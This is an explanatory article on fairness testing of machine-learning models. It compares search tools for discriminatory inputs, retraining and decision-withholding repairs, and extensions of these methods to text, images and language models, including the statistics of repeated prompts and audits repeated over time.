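A developer choosing between AC2 and AC11 would prefer AC11 based on ExpGA's counts and AC2 based on LIMI's. Over all 12 networks, the rank correlation between the two tools' counts is about −0.3, so a network with a high count from one tool tends, if anything, to have a low count from the other. Themis samples at random, so its counts should track the true share of discriminatory inputs best, but they also depend on how many inputs it can run in an hour. To compare models, a tester should estimate the causal discrimination score from a fixed number of random inputs.

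### How retraining works

Zhang and colleagues give a practical reason for wanting many cases: a few are enough to show that a model discriminates, but retraining needs more. Udeshi and colleagues describe the procedure in Aequitas:

1. The tool randomly selects discriminatory instances from its search, equal in number to between 1% and 2% of the training records.
2. It adds them to the training data, with a label for each.
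3. It trains a new model on the enlarged data.
4. It estimates the share of discriminatory inputs for the old and new models from fresh uniform samples.
5. If the share has fallen, it keeps the new model and tries again with 2% to 4%, then 4% to 8%, and so on. Otherwise it stops and returns the best model so far.

Step 4 needs fresh samples because a model can learn the right answers for the added cases and still discriminate elsewhere. If the first round fails, the tool returns the original model. The procedure therefore guarantees only that the estimated discrimination will not increase, although Udeshi and colleagues describe it as guaranteed to reduce discrimination.

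Step 2 is difficult because a real training record has a known outcome, such as a repaid loan, but a generated applicant never had a loan. The tested model can't supply the missing label, because it gives the twins different ones. Udeshi and colleagues leave labelling outside their method and suggest a majority vote of several classifiers. ADF and EIDIG use such a vote, according to *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*.

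The vote can reproduce the original bias. The toy network from the first section refuses applicants in income band 2 from group 0 but approves those from group 1. Other models trained on the same records may do the same, in which case their majority would label one twin "refuse" and the other "approve", and retraining on those labels would reinforce the discrimination. Tao and colleagues describe the vote for ADF and EIDIG as using models that never receive the protected attribute. Such models must give both twins the same label, but they can still learn bias through proxies.

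Adding every generated case would also distort the training data. Udeshi and colleagues point out that the search targets discriminatory cases, so the cases it finds do not follow the distribution of real people. ADF found 233,664 discriminatory instances for age in German Credit, a dataset with 600 training records. If a developer added them all, real borrowers would make up about 0.3% of the new data, and many of the generated cases would be nearly identical to one another.

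Papers set different limits on how many generated cases they add for retraining. Fan and colleagues add cases equal to 10% of the original dataset, and *Latent Imitator* adds 30%. ADF and EIDIG add 5% of the cases they generated, which is a much looser limit when the dataset is small. For age in German Credit, 5% of the cases ADF generated would be 11,683, or 19 for every real record.

### What retraining achieved

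Udeshi and colleagues retrained all six of their classifiers and estimated the share of discriminatory inputs before and after.

| Classifier | Before | After | Relative reduction | Cases added, as a share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair SVM | 3.86% | 2.89% | 25% | 15.6% |
| SVM | 0.33% | 0.12% | 64% | 26.9% |
| Neural network | 0.39% | 0.28% | 30% | 23.7% |
| Random forest | 8.84% | 6.68% | 24% | 32.4% |
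| Decision tree | 0.48% | 0.027% | 94% | 10.6% |
| Ensemble | 7.73% | 6.06% | 22% | 28.3% |

The 94% improvement that the paper highlights is for the decision tree. The average is 43.2%, and the neural network improved by only 30%. The decision tree's improvement was also small in absolute terms. Retraining removed discrimination on about 0.45% of inputs for the decision tree, compared with 2.16% for the random forest, whose relative reduction was only 24%. The SVM's improvement is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for its share of discriminatory inputs ran from 0.14% to 0.51% before retraining, and the interval after retraining extends up to 0.14%.

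ADF's developers report that retraining reduced discrimination by an average of 57.2% on tabular data and 60.2% on text. Zhang and colleagues, who developed EIDIG, report a reduction of 80.03% "with a limited accuracy loss". Fan and colleagues report that after retraining, more than 97% of the discriminatory instances ExpGA found no longer received discriminatory decisions, and that accuracy on ordinary records hardly changed. Udeshi and colleagues give no accuracy figures for their retrained models.

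These percentages can't be used to rank the methods, because the studies retrained different models on different data, added different numbers of cases and started from different levels of discrimination. They also tested on different inputs. Aequitas used fresh random inputs, while ExpGA used cases that its own search had produced. Such cases tend to resemble the ones used for retraining, so the 97% could mean that the model learned to handle one kind of applicant.

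*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* provides a more direct comparison, using one network trained on the Adult dataset. When the researchers randomly changed the protected attributes of real records, the decision changed for 9.33% of records with the original network, 2.61% after retraining with ADF's cases (a 72% reduction) and 1.00% after retraining with EIDIG's (an 89% reduction). EIDIG did better here, but one network is a small sample.

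Akash and colleagues got much less encouraging results when they retrained networks on the discriminatory instances each tool found and then counted again. LIMI's count fell on all 12 networks trained on Adult, by 56% on average. ExpGA's fell on nine and rose on three, for an average reduction of 21%. Themis's count rose on 15 of 20 networks, including all eight trained on Bank Marketing.

Some of the retrained networks also no longer made useful predictions. Three of the four largest reductions with LIMI came from networks with an F1 score of 0, so they correctly identified no high earners. Their accuracy was 76%, about what a network would get by labelling everyone a low earner. On Bank Marketing, retraining on Themis's cases reduced one network's accuracy from 89% to 15%.

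The counts for the failed networks are doubtful. A network that gives everyone the same label cannot discriminate, yet the paper lists 11,208 or 11,209 remaining discriminatory instances for each of the three LIMI networks, and 11,208 for a network that failed after retraining on Themis's cases. Such similar totals from separately retrained networks suggest a counting error. The methods the paper compares with its own repair method may therefore look better or worse than they should, but the collapse in accuracy is still a good reason to check a retrained model's predictions as well as its fairness.

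### Group disparity and other search tools

Retraining against individual discrimination can reduce group disparity, but there is no reason to expect it to eliminate the disparity. It targets the part that comes from treating people with the same profile differently, and doesn't address the part that comes from differences in the groups' composition.

*Latent Imitator* measured both individual discrimination and group disparity after retraining. Individual discrimination fell by 45.67% on random inputs and 32.81% on real records. The gap between groups in favourable-outcome rates shrank by only 9.86%, while the average gap in true and false positive rates shrank by 28.38%. The makeup of the groups may explain why the gap in favourable-outcome rates was harder to close. Retraining did not improve fairness on the German Credit dataset.

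Fixing only some discriminatory cases can create a gap between groups. The four-profile lender from the second section approves half of each group because it favours group A on profile 1 and group B on profile 2. Suppose a local search finds only cases around profile 1 and, after retraining, the lender approves everyone with that profile. Group A's approval rate stays at 50%, but group B's rises to 75%. The causal discrimination score falls from 1/2 to 1/4, while the gap between the groups grows from zero to 25 percentage points.

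A different tool may also find discrimination in a retrained model. The concolic tool PyFair found a discriminatory pair in the Adult network retrained with ADF's cases and in both versions retrained with EIDIG's. The searches took between 4 and 7 hours. These pairs prove that retraining had not eliminated discrimination, but finding one pair is a weak result, since almost any network that receives a protected attribute has one.

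A stricter check would use fresh random samples to measure how common discrimination is, and would also search for discriminatory cases with a tool that was not used to produce the retraining cases.

### Withholding decisions instead of retraining

The repair in *Fairness Invariants*, called Remi, leaves the model unchanged and stops it from deciding about people in regions where it discriminates. It works as follows:

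1. Remi collects pairs of twins and labels each pair "fair" if the two decisions agree and "unfair" if they differ.
2. It trains a decision tree to predict that label from the person's features.
3. It turns the branches that contain mostly unfair pairs into rules.
4. When a new applicant matches a rule, the system withholds its decision and refers the case to a person.

On a simple program that predicts reoffending, Remi produced the rule "aged 20 or under, with at most three prior offences", which covered all 206 discriminatory instances among 6,908 defendants and no one else. On the invented hiring program from the section on random sampling, Remi reduced discriminatory instances from 2,250 to 2, but also blocked 2,670 applicants whom the program treated fairly. About 16% of the 30,000 applicants would therefore need a human decision, more than half of them unnecessarily.

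Remi also reduced discriminatory instances in all 20 neural networks. With cases from Themis, the reduction was 42% to 56% on Adult and 61% to 69% on Bank Marketing. On one Adult network, the rules prevented 3,062 discriminatory decisions but also blocked 1,323 fair ones. The reported reductions on Adult were 71% to 85% with cases from ExpGA and 87% to 95% with cases from LIMI.

Those larger reductions are suspect. Akash and colleagues attribute them to the decision tree having more cases to learn from, but the number of remaining instances was always between about 3,600 and 4,800, whether there were 7,000 or 74,000 to begin with. This would happen if the researchers had counted the remaining instances in a sample of roughly fixed size, and a tool that found more cases would then automatically show a larger percentage reduction. For AC9, the paper also reports that the rules removed 81% of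 ExpGA's instances, though they covered only 41%.

Unlike retraining, Remi avoids the labelling problem and cannot ruin the model's other predictions. It takes less than 30 seconds once the search has finished. However, its rules are harder to read for networks than for simple programs. Each Adult network needed more than 430 rules, with an average of 14 to 19 conditions per rule. The rules also cover only regions that the search reached, so Remi's coverage depends on which tool supplied its cases.

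Withholding a decision also doesn't settle what should happen to the applicant. The human reviewer may share the bias in the training data, and if one group is more common in the blocked regions, its members will wait longer for an answer.

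## Do these strategies work on text, images and language models?

In a table, a tester changes an applicant's sex by changing one number. Text has no such field. A person's sex may show in "she", "actress" or a first name, and in a photograph it shows only in the pattern of thousands of pixels. Small steps are also harder to define. Adding 1 to weekly working hours gives another valid record, but swapping a word for a similar one can change what a sentence means. If the model writes its answer instead of choosing a label, two answers can differ in every word even when the model treats both people equally well.

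The causal discrimination score also has no direct equivalent for text. It needs uniform samples from the input domain, and Zhang and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to get meaningful text by random sampling. Testers have to start from real examples or from rules for writing new ones, so the failure rates they measure depend on which examples or rules they choose.

### Replacing words with the help of gradients

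Zhang and colleagues extended ADF to networks that label online comments as toxic or not. They list the protected terms by hand, and "country" alone has 160 possible values. Matching words against a list also doesn't distinguish "black" used to describe a person from "black" used as a colour.

The networks receive each word as an embedding, a list of 50 numbers that is similar for words used in similar contexts. ADF can therefore compute a gradient for every word. Its global phase works as follows:

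1. It replaces the protected word with each alternative and keeps the twin whose output differs most from the original's.
2. It picks the unprotected word for which the twins' gradients differ most.
3. It looks up the ten words with the most similar embeddings and chooses the one that best matches the direction of the gradient.
4. It makes the same replacement in both twins and checks whether their labels now differ.

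Step 2 looks more sensible than ADF's rule for tables, which changes features whose gradients agree in sign, because replacing a word that affects the twins differently can make their outputs diverge. The local phase then replaces words that have small gradients, for example changing "many" to "several".

In one of the paper's examples, a comment complains that a list of ethnic slurs helps racists. ADF changed "African" to "Latino" to make the twin, then replaced "Jews" with "Gypsies" in both versions, and the network labelled the two versions differently. The ten candidates for replacing "Jews" also included "Christians" and "Nazis". Words with similar embeddings appear in similar contexts but need not mean the same thing. The twins still differ only in the protected word, so the case is a valid test of the network, but the comment no longer makes its author's point.

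Zhang and colleagues ran 16 tests, covering two collections of comments, two kinds of network and four protected attributes. On average, ADF found 2.68 times as many discriminatory cases as random word replacement, and its success rate was 91.7%, compared with 82.69% for random replacement. Most of the lead in cases found comes from the global phase, where gradients helped ADF find more starting points for its local searches. Over all 16 tests, ADF had about 2,800 starting points and random replacement had about 1,200. Gradients made little difference in the local searches themselves, where each starting point yielded roughly 880 cases for ADF and 790 for random replacement. Random replacement was slightly quicker to reach 5,000 cases.

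A slower version of ADF tries every unprotected word with every candidate. It turned 2.4 times as many ordinary comments into discriminatory ones, but each round took nearly five times as long.

In one set of tests, the generated comments differed from the originals by about three words on average, a small change for an 80-word comment. But the count doesn't show whether the result is grammatical. *AEON* (2022), which presents a method for judging such test cases, warns that many word-level techniques introduce grammar errors or rarely used words.

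### Templates and grammars

Testers can avoid broken sentences by writing their own templates, such as "The ___ feels enraged". They fill the gap with different protected terms and compare the model's answers. One widely used set, the EEC, has 8,640 sentences. *BiasFinder* (2021) points out that the set covers only gender and race.

A grammar produces more variety by specifying what can fill each part of a sentence. A rule that allows 20 occupations and 10 emotions yields 200 sentences and 1,900 pairs that differ only in occupation. The tool in *Astraea* (Soremekun, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay, 2020) searches such a grammar in two phases. It first picks sentences at random, then finds the terms that appear most often in the failures and uses them more often in new sentences.

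ASTRAEA tested 18 systems that judge the sentiment of a sentence, fill in a missing word, or work out whom a pronoun refers to. It ran more than 573,000 tests and found over 102,000 violations, a rate of about 18%. The directed phase raised the failure rate by a factor of 1.6. In one case, Google's sentiment service scored "The CEO feels enraged" at −0.7 and "The cleaner feels enraged" at +0.6, although both sentences are negative.

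Many of these tests vary a person's occupation, which the law does not usually protect, so the 18% is not a rate of discrimination by sex or race. ASTRAEA was only 1.03 times as effective at revealing errors as CheckList, a template-based tool. A grammar checker accepted 97.4% of the sentences ASTRAEA generated, and 205 people rated them 81% as meaningful as human-written sentences.

### Changing a face

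To make the twin of a photograph, testers need a model that changes a person's apparent sex or race. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Testing of Deep Image Classification with Adequacy Metrics*, trained a CycleGAN for this purpose. This is a generative adversarial network, like the one in LIMI, but it has two generators, one that turns images of group A into images of group B and one that does the reverse. Training also penalises unnecessary changes, and it pushes the generators to recover the original image after a round trip:

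$$T_{B \to A}(T_{A \to B}(x)) \approx x$$

The generator may also alter hair, make-up, lighting or other features. The round trip does not prevent this, because the second generator can reverse any change that leaves enough information in the image. The researchers trained the model that changes race on images of people of the same sex, which removes one source of unwanted change but not the others. A useful control would be to run each photograph through both generators, so that the person's apparent sex returns to what it was, and test the result. If the label differs from the original photograph's, the editing process alone can explain the failure.

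The researchers' tool, DeepFAIT, then alters pixels in both twins in one of three ways: at random, by ADF's rule for gradients that agree in sign, or by adding camera-like noise. They tested it on two face datasets. In one experiment, they made 40 variants of a network trained on VGGFace, for example by disturbing its weights, and changed the apparent sex in the test photographs. The label changed for 10.90% to 35.63% of the photographs, depending on the variant.

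Those failures are difficult to interpret as discrimination. VGGFace labels photographs with the names of 2,622 people, most of them celebrities. If an edit makes a photograph of an actor look like a woman, a network that names someone else may be right. The second dataset, FairFace, suits the method better because the network estimates age, and that estimate should not depend on sex or race.

Generated images can also test for group disparity. Watanabe, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, compared the true positive rates of three classifiers on generated and real images of skin lesions and found similar patterns across groups. Generated images could help where real images of a group are scarce, if the generator was trained on enough images of that group to depict its lesions correctly.

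### When the same question gets two answers

A fairness test of a language model usually changes a name or a group in a prompt and compares the answers. But language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If one version of the prompt gets an approval and the other a refusal, the difference might be due to chance.

Suppose a model approves one version of an application with probability $p$ and its twin with probability $q$. Single answers to the twins disagree with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. Two answers to the same version also disagree sometimes, with probability $2p(1-p)$ or $2q(1-q)$. Subtracting the average of those two from the first gives

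$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - \big[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\big] = (p-q)^2$$

If $p$ is 60% and $q$ is 40%, the twins get different answers 52% of the time, but two runs of the same version also differ 48% of the time. Comparing pairs of single answers therefore shows a difference of only 4 percentage points, although the approval rates differ by 20. The tester should compare approval rates instead.

When the rates are near 50%, 100 runs of each version can distinguish a gap of about 14 points from chance at 95% confidence, and 1,000 runs can distinguish one of about 4 points. More runs do not help with another problem, which is that a name carries more than sex or race. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found one apparent pattern in its results and traced it to a single name. A workable rule is:

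1. Choose a tolerance in advance, and use several names for each group and several different cases.
2. Send every version the same number of times, in random order and with the same settings.
3. Split the repeated runs of each version in half and compare the halves. This gives the noise floor, the difference to expect when nothing has changed.
4. Calculate a rate for each name, then compare the groups' averages, counting the variation between names in the margin of error.
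5. Report discrimination only if the gap exceeds the tolerance by more than the margin of error, after correcting for the number of comparisons, and appears again in a fresh run.

Turning off a model's randomness makes a test easier to repeat, but the model may still change its answer after any edit, even one unrelated to a demographic group. Testers can check for this by making a neutral edit of about the same size.

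With free text, the tester also has to turn each answer into something measurable. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) asked GPT-4 and LLaMA for career advice and measured refusals, sentiment, politeness and hedging. Both models answered all groups about equally often, but their tone differed between groups. Testers also need to count refusals separately, because a pair of matching refusals doesn't show how the model would treat either person if it answered. In *Bias Similarity Measurement*, Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2026) tested 30 models with more than a million prompts and found that training models to follow instructions mainly taught them to abstain.

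### Searching for prompts that fail

Some recent tools use one language model to write the tests for another. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) starts from 1,508 combinations of a topic, a disadvantaged group and an advantaged group, such as emotional sensitivity, gay men and straight men, and uses GPT-4o mini to write pairs of prompts for each. *GenFair* (2025) builds prompts by combining and mutating descriptions of people. It reports a fault detection rate of 0.73 on GPT-4 and 0.69 on LLaMA 3, compared with 0.54 and 0.51 for templates and 0.39 and 0.36 for ASTRAEA. But *GenFair* collected only one response per test, so some of those faults may be due to random variation.

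*Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions* (2026) comes closer to a directed search. A model rewrites a prompt based on the previous answer, for instance by asking for causes or for differences between groups, until it gets a biased response or has tried five prompts. This produced 262 successful prompts. The researchers discarded the failures, so the total does not indicate how often the tested model gives biased answers. Asking a model to list the differences between two groups tests whether it will repeat stereotypes, not whether it will treat two applicants differently.

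Other studies test a whole system, such as a retrieval-augmented generation system, which looks up passages in a database and adds them to the prompt. In *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025) added each of 21 labels for race, gender, sexual orientation or age to 100 short texts and asked three small models for the sentiment of each result.

| Model | Pairs tested | Sentiment changed |
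|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,100 | 30.19% |
| Mistral-7B | 2,100 | 17.95% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-8B | 2,100 | 33.00% |

Adding a label changed the number of toxic passages among the four the retriever returned in 28.52% of pairs. Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the retriever is the main source of the failures, because race accounted for about half of the changes at both stages. A better test of this would hold the passages fixed and change only the label in the prompt. They used a fixed seed to limit randomness, but the original texts had no label, so part of the effect may come from adding words. The database was also a collection of online comments, about 8% of them toxic, which few businesses would use.

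Results for larger models vary with the task. *Beyond the Binary Gender Bias in LLM Evaluated Insurance Claims* (2026) gave six models 16 versions each of 1,388 vehicle claims, for a total of 133,248 evaluations. Almost all the bias it found concerned non-binary claimants, whom a test comparing only men and women would have left out. Knowledge at Wharton describes experiments with résumés and interview transcripts in which models rated women and people of colour above white men. The study of pain management tested four open-weight models and found no racial or sex difference that remained statistically significant after correction. However, that test used only six cases, so it could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions.

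### The same test a year later

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, ran the same test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. Models from five providers read a start-up's pitch and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The profiles combined 36 names, which signalled gender and one of six origins, with six universities, three of them elite. Each of the 216 profiles went to the model 25 times, and the study used 248,400 calls in total.

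Only one of the four models from 2025, a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same identifier a year later. Facchini sent it exactly the same prompts. The table shows some of the differences in investment, measured in standard deviations.

| Comparison | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite against other university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
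| Women against men | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French against white American names | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

A joint test of nine such differences found that the pattern had changed (p = 0.005). No single change was significant after correction when Facchini treated names, not calls, as the unit of analysis. For example, the preference for French names seems to have disappeared, but each origin had only six names. Joint tests can also overstate significance with as few as 36 names. The evidence for an overall change is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular one. The 2025 responses also did not record which model produced them, so the model is identified from the code that Facchini ran at the time.

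The largest consistent effect was the preference for elite universities. The university a person attended is not a protected attribute, and an investor might defend this preference. It appeared in all 16 runs of the basic pitch, but its size varied. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, it rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, a change that remained statistically significant after correction.

Replacing a model can also change where a disparity appears. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others, and with its 2026 successor the gap was 33 points. Among funded founders, the gap in the amount received fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. An auditor who repeated only the comparison of amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

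A fairness result for a model hosted by a provider therefore applies to the date of the test, and how long it remains valid is unknown. New York City's rule lets employers rely on an audit for a year. Providers' stated notice periods for retiring a model range from none to six months, and OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1 despite its six-month policy. Google redirected requests for one Gemini model to its successor while keeping the old name. An employer could run a small fixed set of prompts every few weeks and repeat the full audit when the results shift or the provider announces a change. Employers that host an open-weight model themselves avoid this problem because they decide when the model changes.

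### Which strategies have carried over

Random sampling has carried over most easily, though testers now sample from names, templates or grammars instead of the whole input domain. The resulting rate describes the prompts generated this way, and it estimates what real users would experience only if their prompts are similar.

Probabilistic search works wherever the tester can define the choices. ASTRAEA's second phase raises the probability of choosing terms that have caused failures, much as Aequitas does with features. *Grammar Based Directed Testing of Machine Learning Systems* (Udeshi and Chattopadhyay, 2019) had already applied Aequitas's robustness assumption to sentences generated from a grammar. Rewriting a prompt after each answer follows the same idea without keeping probabilities.

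Gradient-based searches have been applied to text classifiers and images, but much less to language models. Computing gradients requires a model's weights, which commercial providers do not give testers, and the prompt searches described above use only the models' answers. *From Literature to Practice* (2024) lists ADF, EIDIG, DICE and NeuronFair as tools for tabular data, with only NeuronFair also covering face images.

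Symbolic methods have hardly carried over. A solver could in principle find an embedding that makes a network discriminate, but the 50 numbers it returned would probably not match the embedding of any word. Zhang and colleagues call solving constraints after the embedding step impractical, even for their small three-layer networks. ASTRAEA uses a grammar to restrict which sentences it can write, but the grammar doesn't describe the model, so ASTRAEA cannot prove that a model is fair.
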